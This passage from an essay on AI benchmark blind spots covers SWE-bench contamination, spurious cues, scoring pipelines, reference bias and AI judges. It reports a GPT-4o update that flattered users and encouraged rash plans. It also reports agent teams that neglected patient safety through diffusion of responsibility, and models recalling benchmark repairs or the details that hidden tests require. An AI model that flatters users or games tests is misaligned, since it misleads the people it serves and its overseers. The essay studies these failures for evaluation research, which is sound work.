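Scores may also move together because a larger model trained on more text tends to improve at mathematics, coding and general knowledge at once. Six quite different tests could then rank models almost identically, and a seventh would probably rank them the same way. In that case, a low participation ratio would accurately describe the models.

The evidence is mixed. When Wang adjusted the 12-benchmark scores for model size, the ratio for the top half rose only from 4.80 to 5.11, so size explains little of the overlap that remains among stronger models. Those models may still resemble each other because developers use similar data and training methods. But the six newer and six older benchmarks ranked only about 62% of model pairs in the same order, when chance would give 50%, and one general ability can't easily explain such weak agreement.

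*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a cybersecurity audit, found that a single direction accounted for 95.25% of the variation in scores on 23 tasks. The audit covered only ten models, and the result could mean that the tasks overlap, the models are alike, or both.

A more serious drawback of using correlations to find blind spots is that they ignore how high the scores are. If every model scores exactly 30 points lower on Java repairs than on Python repairs, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. The Java test then looks redundant, even though it is the only one that reveals the drop.

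Sha and Zhao found a correlation of 0.84 between scores on simple Python, Java and JavaScript tasks in a benchmark of how well models call software functions, and concluded that the tasks test the same skill. That may be a good reason to drop two of the three languages when ranking models. Before dropping them from a search for failures, a developer would also need to compare the average scores across the three languages.

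### From a gap to a failure

An inventory can prove that a benchmark has no items from a particular source, but it can't show how much of real use comes from that source or how often the model fails on it. Both quantities are terms in the formula for the overall failure rate. For example, anyone can read MMLU's questions and confirm that none is about the Cuban Missile Crisis, but a language model has probably seen a great deal of text about the crisis in training and may answer such questions well.

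Researchers find gaps only in the categories they count. A survey of human languages would not reveal that SWE-bench has no compilers, and a survey of software projects would not reveal that safety tests are mostly in English. The next step after finding a gap is to test models on tasks from the missing source.

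## Moving a model to a new source, and failures found after release

Researchers testing a model on a missing source would ideally keep the task the same and change only where the items come from. But items from a new source may also be harder, and the model may have seen the old items in training, so a lower score can have several causes.

Researchers who work on images met this problem early. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites 2018 studies on two examples. A diagnostic model trained at one hospital may do poorly at another with different patients or equipment, and a model trained to recognise animals may misclassify photographs taken under new conditions. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study of a model trained to spot collapsed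 lungs in medical images. Many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a chest tube, inserted to treat the condition, and the model learned to detect the tube.

### The same kind of repair in other repositories

Researchers can test the same models on the many GitHub repositories outside SWE-bench's 12. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) first tested how much models already knew about the benchmark's repositories. They gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models only a repository's name and an issue's text, without any code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file that the real repair had changed.

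| Source of the issues | Issues | Average accuracy of the ten models | Range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67% | 60–76% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 64% | 57–71% |
| Newer issues from SWE-bench's repositories | 217 | 50% | 43–59% |
| Seven other popular Python repositories | 245 | 50% | 46–56% |
| Eleven C# repositories | 75 | 25% | 20–36% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have a bias towards SWE-bench's repositories, but these results support that only weakly. If knowing a repository helped, the models should have done better on new issues from SWE-bench's repositories than on issues from the other seven, but the two averages are almost the same. The 17-point drop is between Verified and the newer issues, which would make sense if the models had seen the benchmark's own issues and repairs in training. The pattern is similar among issues whose text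 doesn't reveal a file path, where the averages are 59% for Verified, 39% for newer issues from the same repositories and 37% for the other seven.

The seven other repositories include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which are widely used, so models have probably seen a lot of their code. The result is therefore weak evidence about obscure or private code. The C# repositories are a bigger change, and accuracy on them was much lower, although they have about as many files as the Python ones and issues of similar length. The models may know these projects less well, or C# paths may be harder to guess.

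A second test gave some sign of bias towards the repositories. Liang and colleagues deleted the functions each repair had changed and asked eight of the models to rewrite them without their specifications. They then measured the share of five-token runs (tokens are words or parts of words) that matched the real repair. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories and 13.9% on the other Python repositories. The largest drop was again from the benchmark's own items to newer ones.

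*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tests whether models can repair software, rather than just guess a path or recite a function. It uses 1,319 issues from 93 Python repositories, all created between January 2024 and April 2025. The models worked as agents, which means they could run commands and edit files as they worked through a task. The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resolved 19.25% of the new issues, compared with 43.20% of those in SWE-bench Verified with the same settings.

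Most of that drop remains when the issues come from the same repositories. The new set includes 216 issues from eight of SWE-bench's repositories, and the agent resolved 22.96% of them. It resolved 18.89% of the 1,103 issues from other repositories. So the agent lost about 20 of the 24 points on new issues from SWE-bench's own repositories, and only about four more on issues from other repositories. With groups of this size, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

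The gap may also be smaller than the agent's real advantage from familiarity. The other repositories average 68,000 lines of code, compared with 223,000 for SWE-bench's, and the agent generally did better on small projects. Without that advantage, it should have scored higher on the other repositories.

Memory of the benchmark could explain much of the 20-point drop, but so could a difference in difficulty. Software engineers had removed vague issues and over-strict tests from Verified, while an automated process assembled the new set. On the new set, the agent resolved 48% of issues that needed fewer than five changed lines in one file, but under 10% of those that needed changes to three or more files. A benchmark with more small repairs would therefore give a higher score even if the model had seen none of them.

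The dates of the new issues suggest that a model doesn't benefit much from an issue merely being public. The agent's success rate was fairly steady across issues from early 2024 to early 2025, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and cannot have trained on the latest ones. If the model had memorised most public repairs, it should have done better on the older issues. SWE-bench's own items may be a special case because so many people have copied and discussed them.

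### Disguising a familiar repository

Researchers can separate familiarity from difficulty by keeping the same issues and changing how the repository looks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, did this with a program that sits between the agent and the code and replaces the repository's own names for files, classes and functions. A class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. When the agent types a command, the program translates the new names back, and the original code runs.

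The researchers also reworded the issues, changed the order of functions within files and rewrote code near the bug in a different form. They kept a reordered or rewritten version only if it still had the bug and still passed the tests that had passed before. They then ran an agent on the original tasks, on tasks with only the names changed and on tasks with the full disguise:

| Model | Original | New names only | Full disguise |
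|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

Gemini's drop is the largest, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs that models had memorised them. For the other three models, new names caused most of the drop. Rewording the issue didn't change the scores of two of them and lowered the third's by two points, so a benchmark's makers can't remove the effect of familiarity just by paraphrasing the questions.

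However, names carry meaning, so a programmer might also take longer to fix a database query labelled as a ledger, even in a project they had never seen. Chen, Yang and colleagues checked for this by disguising 110 issues created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model resolved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise.

This check is useful but weak. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini solved about a quarter fewer issues with the disguise. A proportional drop here would be four or five issues, which a trial of 110 could miss by chance. The check also used only one model. In a separate test, on questions about the code of three repositories outside SWE-bench, the disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 70.35 to 65.71 and DeepSeek's from 72.97 to 72.42. So new names may make some tasks harder even outside SWE-bench, unless GPT-5.4-mini had seen those repositories in training too.

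The agents' behaviour is better evidence that familiarity matters. The disguise more than tripled GPT-5.4-mini's input tokens on Verified, but raised them by only 22% on the newer issues. We would expect this if the agent already had to search through the newer code but normally skipped some of that searching in the older code. More than 80% of the extra actions on Verified were used to explore the repository. In one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the disguise, and made the same repair both times.

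Chen, Yang and colleagues also tested directly for memorised tasks. They revealed each issue to a model a little at a time, and experts checked whether the model supplied details it had not yet seen. They found clear signs of memory for more than 65% of the tasks, but this figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which it may sometimes have guessed. For more than 18% of the tasks, the models recalled details of the actual repair or its tests, which are much harder to guess.

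The disguise experiment partly resembles the one in which Ros-Freixedes and colleagues aligned the same reads to a different pig reference. Both kept the underlying evidence fixed and changed how well it matched a familiar standard. The comparison is a loose inference, because an aligner drops a read that scores too low, while a model can keep searching an unfamiliar repository until it finds what it needs.

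### When scores on two sources rise together

A developer who knows that a narrow test overstates performance may still want to use it to choose between models. There is good evidence that this often works. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images. They measured each model's accuracy on new items from its training source and on items from a different source. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models usually fell close to a straight line:

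Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the new source) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the old source) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where accuracy has little room to rise. The values of a and b depend on the two sources.

The fit was often very close. For 1,060 models tested on a rebuilt version of a popular image benchmark, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on the new images. For 162 models that classified satellite images, it accounted for 98.4%, even though the new images came from later years and the researchers scored each model on the region of the world where it did worst. The fit was looser for animal photographs from new cameras, where the line accounted for 88% of the variation among models first trained on a large general set of images and 54% among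 the others.

Ben-David and colleagues' limit on errors in a new source would have allowed almost any of these results, but the models' results in the sources that Miller and colleagues tried were much more regular than the theory required. A narrow test may therefore be a fairly good guide to which model is best in other sources.

It is a poor guide to how often that model will fail. Suppose that a is 1 and b is −0.5 for some pair of sources:

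| Model | Accuracy on the old source | Accuracy on the new source |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | 95% | 87% |
| Second | 90% | 78% |
| Third | 80% | 63% |

The models stay in the same order, but the best model's failure rate rises from 5% to about 13%. Nobody can work out a and b from the old source alone. Testers who have correct answers for some items from the new source can run a few models on those items, fit the line and estimate how other models will do on the new source.

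The file-guessing results from Liang and colleagues fit this pattern. The ten models' average accuracy fell from 67% on Verified to 25% on the C# repositories, but the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.81. OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet were the top three on both tests. A company with C# code could have used the Python scores to choose a model for this task, but it would have expected far more correct answers than it got. Ten models are too few to show that the pattern holds for coding in general.

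### Cues that stop working

Miller and colleagues also found a medical case in which the pattern did not hold. They trained models to detect tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals, then tested them on samples from another hospital, which stained and photographed its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one, where 50% is no better than guessing whether a sample contained a tumour. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation.

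The chest-tube example shows how the ranking of two models can even reverse at a new source. Suppose that 80% of the collapsed lungs in one hospital's images appear with a tube. A model that detects only tubes will catch 80% of the cases there but none in an emergency department where patients have not yet been treated. Another model might use the appearance of the lungs themselves and catch 75% in both places. The first hospital's test would favour the tube model, even though the other model is better in the emergency department.

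A cue like the tube is called a spurious correlation because it goes along with the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically which changes of source reveal that a model depends on such cues, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears under those changes. They then audited leading datasets for testing models on new sources. Most still showed accuracy on the line, so they concluded that most are unsuitable for testing whether models rely on spurious cues.

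The audit doesn't show that the pattern is rare in real use. Cues may often keep working when the source changes, and datasets with the pattern would then represent ordinary conditions fairly. Anyone planning to use the model needs to know whether the cue keeps working in their particular setting, which a test on the old source can't show. Stanford HAI, in its account of the research, recommends giving priority to benchmarks without the pattern. This is sensible for medical diagnosis, where a failed cue could lead the model to miss a serious illness.

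Even when models that do better on the old source also do better on the new one overall, the pattern may not hold for every kind of item. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested 1,800 models that had been trained on chest X-rays from four collections to say whether an image showed anything abnormal. On 71,433 images from a fifth collection, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on the old sources. A program then searched for a large group of the new images on which the correlation was as low as possible. It found a group of 55,000, or 77% of the new images, with a correlation of −0.60, so models that did better on the old sources tended to do worse on these images.

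An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose model A beats model B on the old source. On 770 of 1,000 new images, A gets 70% right and B gets 72%. On the other 230, A gets 95% right and B gets 60%. Overall, A scores about 76% and B about 69%, although B does slightly better on the group that makes up more than three quarters of the images.

The search probably didn't find this group of images by chance. The researchers chose the images using some of the models and confirmed the negative correlation on others. Random groups of images had a strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty or bad labels alone would not explain the negative correlation.

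However, the search used the models' results on those same images, so a hospital could not have picked out the 55,000 in advance. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues partly describe the selected images, reporting that models that improved overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. But one label for pleural conditions applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of the whole set, so it only weakly distinguishes the selected images. A correlation of −0.60 also doesn't show how much worse the leading models were.

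The reversed group, defined by a correlation of −0.3 or lower, made up 6% of a set of drawings, about a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs and nearly half of a set of online comments. In an earlier version of their summary, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the overall correlation was "often" an artifact of combining different kinds of items. They softened this to "can be" in the published version.

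More general models are vulnerable to misleading cues too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes a benchmark that tests for this vulnerability in models that handle both images and text, and the best model scored 37.9%. The result shows that such cues can mislead capable models, but because the benchmark concentrates on them, it doesn't measure how often this happens in everyday use.

### From one agent to a team

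Developers can also miss a failure because they test a model alone and then use it in a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) kept the model, task and data the same and changed only the number of agents. In one version, a single agent wrote a small program. In the other, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, and all nine agents ran on the same model.

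In one task, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the first goal. Treating 27 and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445 a patient, so the program could not meet both goals. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

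Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single Mythos Preview agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times, so a few unlucky runs can't explain the largest gaps.

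The models ranked very differently on a second task, in which the agents had to build a program that recommended 50 of 90 news articles, with many views but little misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Half of the articles were misinformation, so any list of 50 had to include at least five misinformation articles, which made the stated goal of 5% or less impossible to meet. This doesn't affect the comparison between teams and single agents, because both faced the same limit.

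So a model's score when working alone didn't predict how a team of its copies would behave, and neither did the team's result on another task. More single-agent tests would not have revealed the problem. Nor would a survey of topics or languages, because it would not record the number of agents.

Srinivasan and colleagues think the main cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A coder who has written one part of the sepsis program may never run the whole thing, or may notice that it misses patients and decide that this is outside the assigned task. The researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting statistically for those three behaviours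 reduced the difference to 4 points.

The adjustment makes diffusion of responsibility plausible but doesn't prove it. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Changing how the team worked gave more direct evidence. When the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole sepsis program and wrote a safety document for everyone, the teams scored about as well as single agents. The same changes worked on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, whose team remained 8 points behind. Having the agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help.

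These gaps don't show how often teams behave worse than single agents in general, because the researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had already found a difference and tested only Anthropic's models. The safety score also rewards unlimited caution, since a program that treated every patient would get full marks. A lower score therefore means the team gave more weight to cost. That is a serious failure when a missed case is fatal, but it is different from being unable to detect sepsis.

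### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some failures are discovered only after a model's release. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

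By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company tested before the release and why it went ahead.

OpenAI had used fixed sets of questions to measure mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests focused on harm a malicious user might cause but also covered some sensitive subjects, such as suicide and health. Expert staff spent time talking to the model. Finally, a small number of ChatGPT users tried the update, and OpenAI compared their ratings and behaviour with those of people using the existing version.

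None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI also says that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus. In the formula for the overall failure rate, one source's share of use had grown, while the tests had stayed much the same. An agreeable answer can do far more harm to someone about to make a rash decision than it does in a mathematics test.

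OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, each of which had looked helpful on its own, combined to cause the problem. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward in training, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It reports no results from removing the changes one at a time, so each one's contribution remains uncertain.

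A single case can't show how often such tests succeed. OpenAI says it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, but it doesn't say how many others it held back because a test found a fault. The public seldom hears about such updates, or about failures that nobody notices. OpenAI also wrote this account of its own mistake in hindsight. It may well be right that a sycophancy test would have caught the problem, but it doesn't report running one on the withdrawn model.

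Missing tests were only part of the problem. Before the release, a few of the expert staff said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their comments against good test scores and users' favourable reactions, and decided to release the update. It later wrote that the experts had been picking up on "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics."

The trial with real users took place in ChatGPT itself, so no source was missing. Its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training. Users in the trial may have seen many sycophantic answers, but if users liked being flattered, those answers would earn good ratings in both training and the trial, and OpenAI's measures could count them as successes. The fault resembles the one that Hansen and colleagues found in Merqury, which overrated genome assemblies that shared data with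 the reads used to check them, though the comparison is an inference.

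## When the answer key or filter discards the evidence

If OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update counted sycophantic answers as successes, that was a matching loss, because the company received the evidence but scored it wrongly. Similar losses can occur when a program extracts the answer from a model's output or compares it with a key, or earlier, when a benchmark's makers decide which items to keep.

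### Answers that the program cannot read

A scoring program has to find a model's final answer before marking it, but some outputs don't contain one. Yang and Hou (*Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, 2026) gave three Qwen models 150 questions from the mathematics test MATH and limited each output to 2,048 tokens. Of the 450 outputs, 49 hit the limit before reaching a final answer. So did 5 of 300 outputs from two DeepSeek models, but none of the 750 outputs on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test.

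The program marked 373 of Qwen's MATH outputs correct, an accuracy of 82.9%. Of the other 77 outputs, 49 were unfinished, but anyone who saw only the accuracy would probably assume that all 77 contained wrong answers. A developer might fix unfinished outputs by raising the token limit, which wouldn't correct wrong answers. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the DeepSeek models finished all five of the answers they had left incomplete and got three right. Yang and Hou didn't repeat Qwen's MATH test with the higher limit, so it is unclear how many of the 49 would have been right.

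Programs also miss answers that models have given. The Open LLM Leaderboard required models to end each mathematics answer with a set sentence, and its program often found no answer if a model used other words or put the answer in a box. It also treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, reports in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) that it re-evaluated 3,751 models with a better program. Scores rose by an average of 4.66 points, and those of DeepSeek's models almost tripled.

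A single setting can have an even larger effect. In the cybersecurity audit *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, one benchmark's software cut off each model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so it never reached an answer. Correcting the settings raised its score by 85.9 points.

Benchmark makers also have to decide how to count an unreadable output. *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning test, counts it as wrong. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) leaves such outputs out, which hardly matters there because 99.9% of the outputs were readable. But the cybersecurity audit includes a case in which a program could read only 2 of 1,000 outputs, both correct, so the model scored 0.2% if the rest were counted as wrong and 100% if they were left out. Even closely related models can differ greatly in how often their outputs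 are unreadable. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a program failed to read 97.6% of the smallest EuroLLM model's answers to ARC-Challenge, but almost none of the next larger model's.

In terms of read mapping, the model's output is the read, the expected form of the answer is the reference, and the token limit and answer-extraction rules act as the mapper's minimum score. The comparison works best when the model finishes its answer but gives it in an unexpected form, because a better program can recover the answer from the stored output, as a laboratory can remap stored reads. An unfinished output contains no answer to recover, so developers have to run the model again.

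The direction of error can also differ between read mapping and benchmarks. An aligner that loses reads with an alternative allele makes the person's genome look more like the reference, which hides variants. Counting unreadable outputs as wrong in a benchmark can make the model look worse than it is, though leaving those outputs out can hide real failures.

Such errors can change which model looks better. On MATH, the DeepSeek models scored 7.89 points below Qwen. Yang and Hou then had three AI judges recheck answers that the scoring program might have wrongly rejected. When they also counted the answers that all three judges accepted, DeepSeek led by 6.89 points.

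Yang and Hou caution that the rechecking was uneven, covering 70 of DeepSeek's 75 rejected outputs but only 24 of Qwen's 77. That probably doesn't explain the reversal, because 49 of the 53 Qwen outputs they didn't recheck had no final answer, and the other four could have added less than a point. It is less certain that the judges were right. They marked all 100 control answers correctly, but no person checked their decisions on the disputed answers.

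### Reference bias in translation

Translation researchers use the term "reference bias" too. They mean scores that favour translations resembling the human translation that serves as the answer key.

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, give the example of a Chinese sentence that a machine translated as "But all this is beyond the control of you." One professional team translated it as "But all this is beyond your control", and another as "But you can't choose that." The first team's version contains six of the machine's nine words and four of its eight pairs of adjacent words. The second team's version contains two of the machine's words and none of its pairs.

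BLEU, a long-established automatic score, combines shares like these for runs of one to four words and penalises translations that are too short. The machine's sentence would therefore score much lower if the key happened to be "But you can't choose that."

Here the machine's translation corresponds to the read and the human translation to the reference. The word runs work rather like an aligner's seeds, since one changed word breaks every run that contains it. But BLEU has no minimum score, so it gives an unusual translation a lower score instead of discarding it. Also, a sentence can have many correct translations, whereas a read comes from one place in the genome, so even a flawless reference will penalise some good translations.

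Fomicheva and Specia concluded that human judges are also strongly biased towards the reference, although people ought to recognise a correct translation in different words. They asked 20 English speakers to rate 100 machine translations from 1 to 5, according to how much of the reference's meaning each one conveyed. The judges worked in four groups of five, each with a different set of references. The groups' average ratings ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. For the sentence above, the average was 3.4 in the group that saw "beyond your control" and between 2.0 and 2.8 in the others.

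Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, disputed this conclusion. They found that the original confidence intervals were too narrow. With corrected intervals, the data no longer showed that judges agreed more when they shared a reference. The group averages differed by 0.76 points, but individual averages differed by as much as 0.97 even among judges who saw the same references, so the difference between groups doesn't settle the matter either.

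Ma, Graham and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which judges rated the same translations against an ordinary reference and, separately, against a version in which a professional had corrected the machine's mistakes. The corrected version keeps any wording that is unusual but sound, so a translation shouldn't lose marks for being different. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.89, but BLEU scores correlated at only 0.40 with the ratings based on corrected versions. In a second experiment, on translations from English into Spanish, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59.

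These results are good evidence against a strong bias in human judges, especially since Fomicheva and Specia had chosen sentences where the choice of reference strongly affected automatic scores. They don't rule out a small bias, but the evidence for reference bias is much stronger for BLEU than for people.

Some newer automatic scores come from a trained network that receives both the original sentence and the reference. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) tested which matters more by replacing one or the other with an unrelated sentence when scoring good translations. For German-to-English translations, replacing the original lowered the average score given by COMET, a widely used network, from 0.89 to 0.85, while replacing the reference lowered it to 0.43. COMET therefore depends far more on resemblance to the reference than on faithfulness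 to the original.

This dependence does more harm when the machine translates better than the person who wrote the reference. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined annual competitions in which experts rated the human references alongside the machine translations. A human reference came first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of the three pairs in 2024. Experts found errors in 19% to 87% of the reference's segments, depending on the year and language pair. A machine can lose points for avoiding those errors, just as long-read methods lost points for finding real variants that an early truth set lacked.

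### AI judges and the keys they receive

Developers often use a language model to grade answers against a key. The model can accept an answer worded differently from the key, but it may also ignore the key or follow an incorrect one.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct answers in a key with wrong ones and told 13 AI judges to mark by the altered key. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Judges often rejected answers that matched the altered key, though less often when the replacement agreed with what they had learned in training. A judge that marks this way may accept a correct answer when the key is wrong, but it may also reject an up-to-date answer if the facts have changed since its training.

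Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, found judges that relied too heavily on the text they were given. The judges checked details an AI agent enters when it uses another program, such as the ID of a rental car. The researchers placed the correct value in a list with seven wrong ones and cut the text off after 1,000 characters. The correct value came before the cut in one version and after it in the other, while a wrong value was visible in both.

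The measure was the chance that a judge would score a correct value above a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. With the correct value visible, the chance ranged from 92% to nearly 100% across the four judges. With it hidden, the range was 40% to 49%. When the comparison was limited to the visible wrong value, the correct one scored higher only 27% to 40% of the time, so the judges tended to score the wrong value higher. For the three judges that also received the full text, the chance rose back to more than 98%.

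These two studies are compatible. Lee and colleagues mostly tested facts that the judges had learned in training, while no judge in the other study could have known a particular car's ID in advance. A judge may therefore follow a key most closely when it has no other way to notice a mistake.

Even two carefully made keys can give the same output different scores. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) scored one annotator's output for a multilingual benchmark against two human-made keys, and the result was 91.62 with one and 86.67 with the other. The gap was 7.55 points in Hindi, but there was no clear gap in Swedish. The design is close to the pig experiment by Ros-Freixedes and colleagues, with the output in place of the reads and the key in place of the reference. An AI judge complicates the comparison because, unlike an aligner, it also uses its own knowledge.

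### Tests written for one repair

Software tests are also answer keys, and they should accept any repair that works, whatever names the programmer uses. SWE-bench takes its tests from the original repair, and some of them depend on details that aren't in the issue. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular details of the code, and in another 18.8% they checked for features that weren't requested in the issue.

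Overly strict tests also favor models that have seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model mentioned in its written reasoning that a later version of Django had introduced the parameter the hidden tests required.

OpenAI had audited only tasks that were difficult for o3. To estimate how common over-strict tests are overall, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two AI models to examine every task and flagged those whose tests both models judged too strict. In a trial on tasks with known faults, the pair caught 89% of the tasks with over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Across the full benchmarks, they flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks.

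Aggarwal and Hu then used a model to loosen the flagged tests in Verified and rechecked 2,186 failed repairs from the 30 best entries. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Counting them as correct would raise each entry's total by 33 to 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points. But some of these repairs are probably wrong, because 29% of the failed repairs also passed when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged.

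Weak tests cause the opposite error by accepting wrong repairs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites an estimate that agents can pass 5.3% of Verified tasks without fixing the issue. Aggarwal and Hu cite the SWE-ABS study, in which stronger tests rejected about a fifth of the previously accepted repairs from the top 30 entries. At that rate, an entry credited with 75% of tasks would lose 15 points, though some of the new tests may be too strict. On these figures, the two kinds of error could be similar in size, so a benchmark's overall score might be roughly right even though it credited many wrong repairs and rejected many sound ones.

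In this case the model's repair corresponds to the read, the original repair and its tests to the reference, and passing every test to the threshold. An aligner deducts a few points for a small mismatch, but a repair that fails one test gets no credit. A wrong repair that passes them all resembles a read from elsewhere in the genome that maps to the site and distorts the count.

### Choosing which items to keep

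Benchmark makers can also lose evidence before they test any model. The review that produced SWE-bench Verified kept 500 of 1,699 tasks, but the later audits still found many over-strict tests that it had missed. Removing tasks with vague issues makes scoring fairer, but real users write vague bug reports, so Verified can provide little evidence of how a model handles them.

Some benchmark makers also drop items when annotators disagree about the answer, much as the Genome in a Bottle consortium left out regions where its methods disagreed. Suppose three people label 1,000 online comments as abusive or harmless. They agree on 900 and disagree on 100, many of which are in a dialect that some of the annotators don't know. According to people who know the dialect, a model mislabels 5% of the undisputed comments and 40% of the disputed ones. Its overall error rate is 8.5%, but a benchmark without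 the disputed comments would show 5%.

Disagreement between models and the key is also a poor reason to delete a question. In the cybersecurity audit, most models disagreed with the key on 1,140 questions. An automated checker that searched for evidence reviewed 998 of these and found 238 errors in the key and 653 false alarms. Deleting all 998 would remove nearly three sound questions for every faulty one. It would also hide failures, because most models got those sound questions wrong.

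When a filter keeps only items whose answers people or models agree on, each candidate item corresponds to a read, the most common answer to the reference, and the required level of agreement to the mapping threshold. The analogy is fairly close because the filter is most likely to discard items that fit the common answer poorly. But disagreement can also mean that a question has no single right answer, whereas a read that fails to map still came from a definite place.

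Other benchmark makers keep only questions that a model fails. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students in a graduate AI course to submit five questions each that looked easy for people but that leading models had failed around October 2025. They began with about 287 questions and removed duplicates, questions that models solved easily and questions that were too hard for people, which left 235.

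A set chosen this way can show that a weakness exists, but a model's score on it is a poor measure of how often the model fails in ordinary use. Chance also affects the selection. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of failing each of 1,000 questions, and a researcher keeps the 300 or so that it fails. On a second attempt, the same model will get about 210 of those right without having improved.

The students chose questions that the models they used had failed, which also puts those models at a disadvantage against newer ones. Santelmo and colleagues found large gains between successive versions of the same models, and GPT-5.5 answered about 84% of the text-only questions correctly. Much of the improvement may be real, but the comparison probably exaggerates it.

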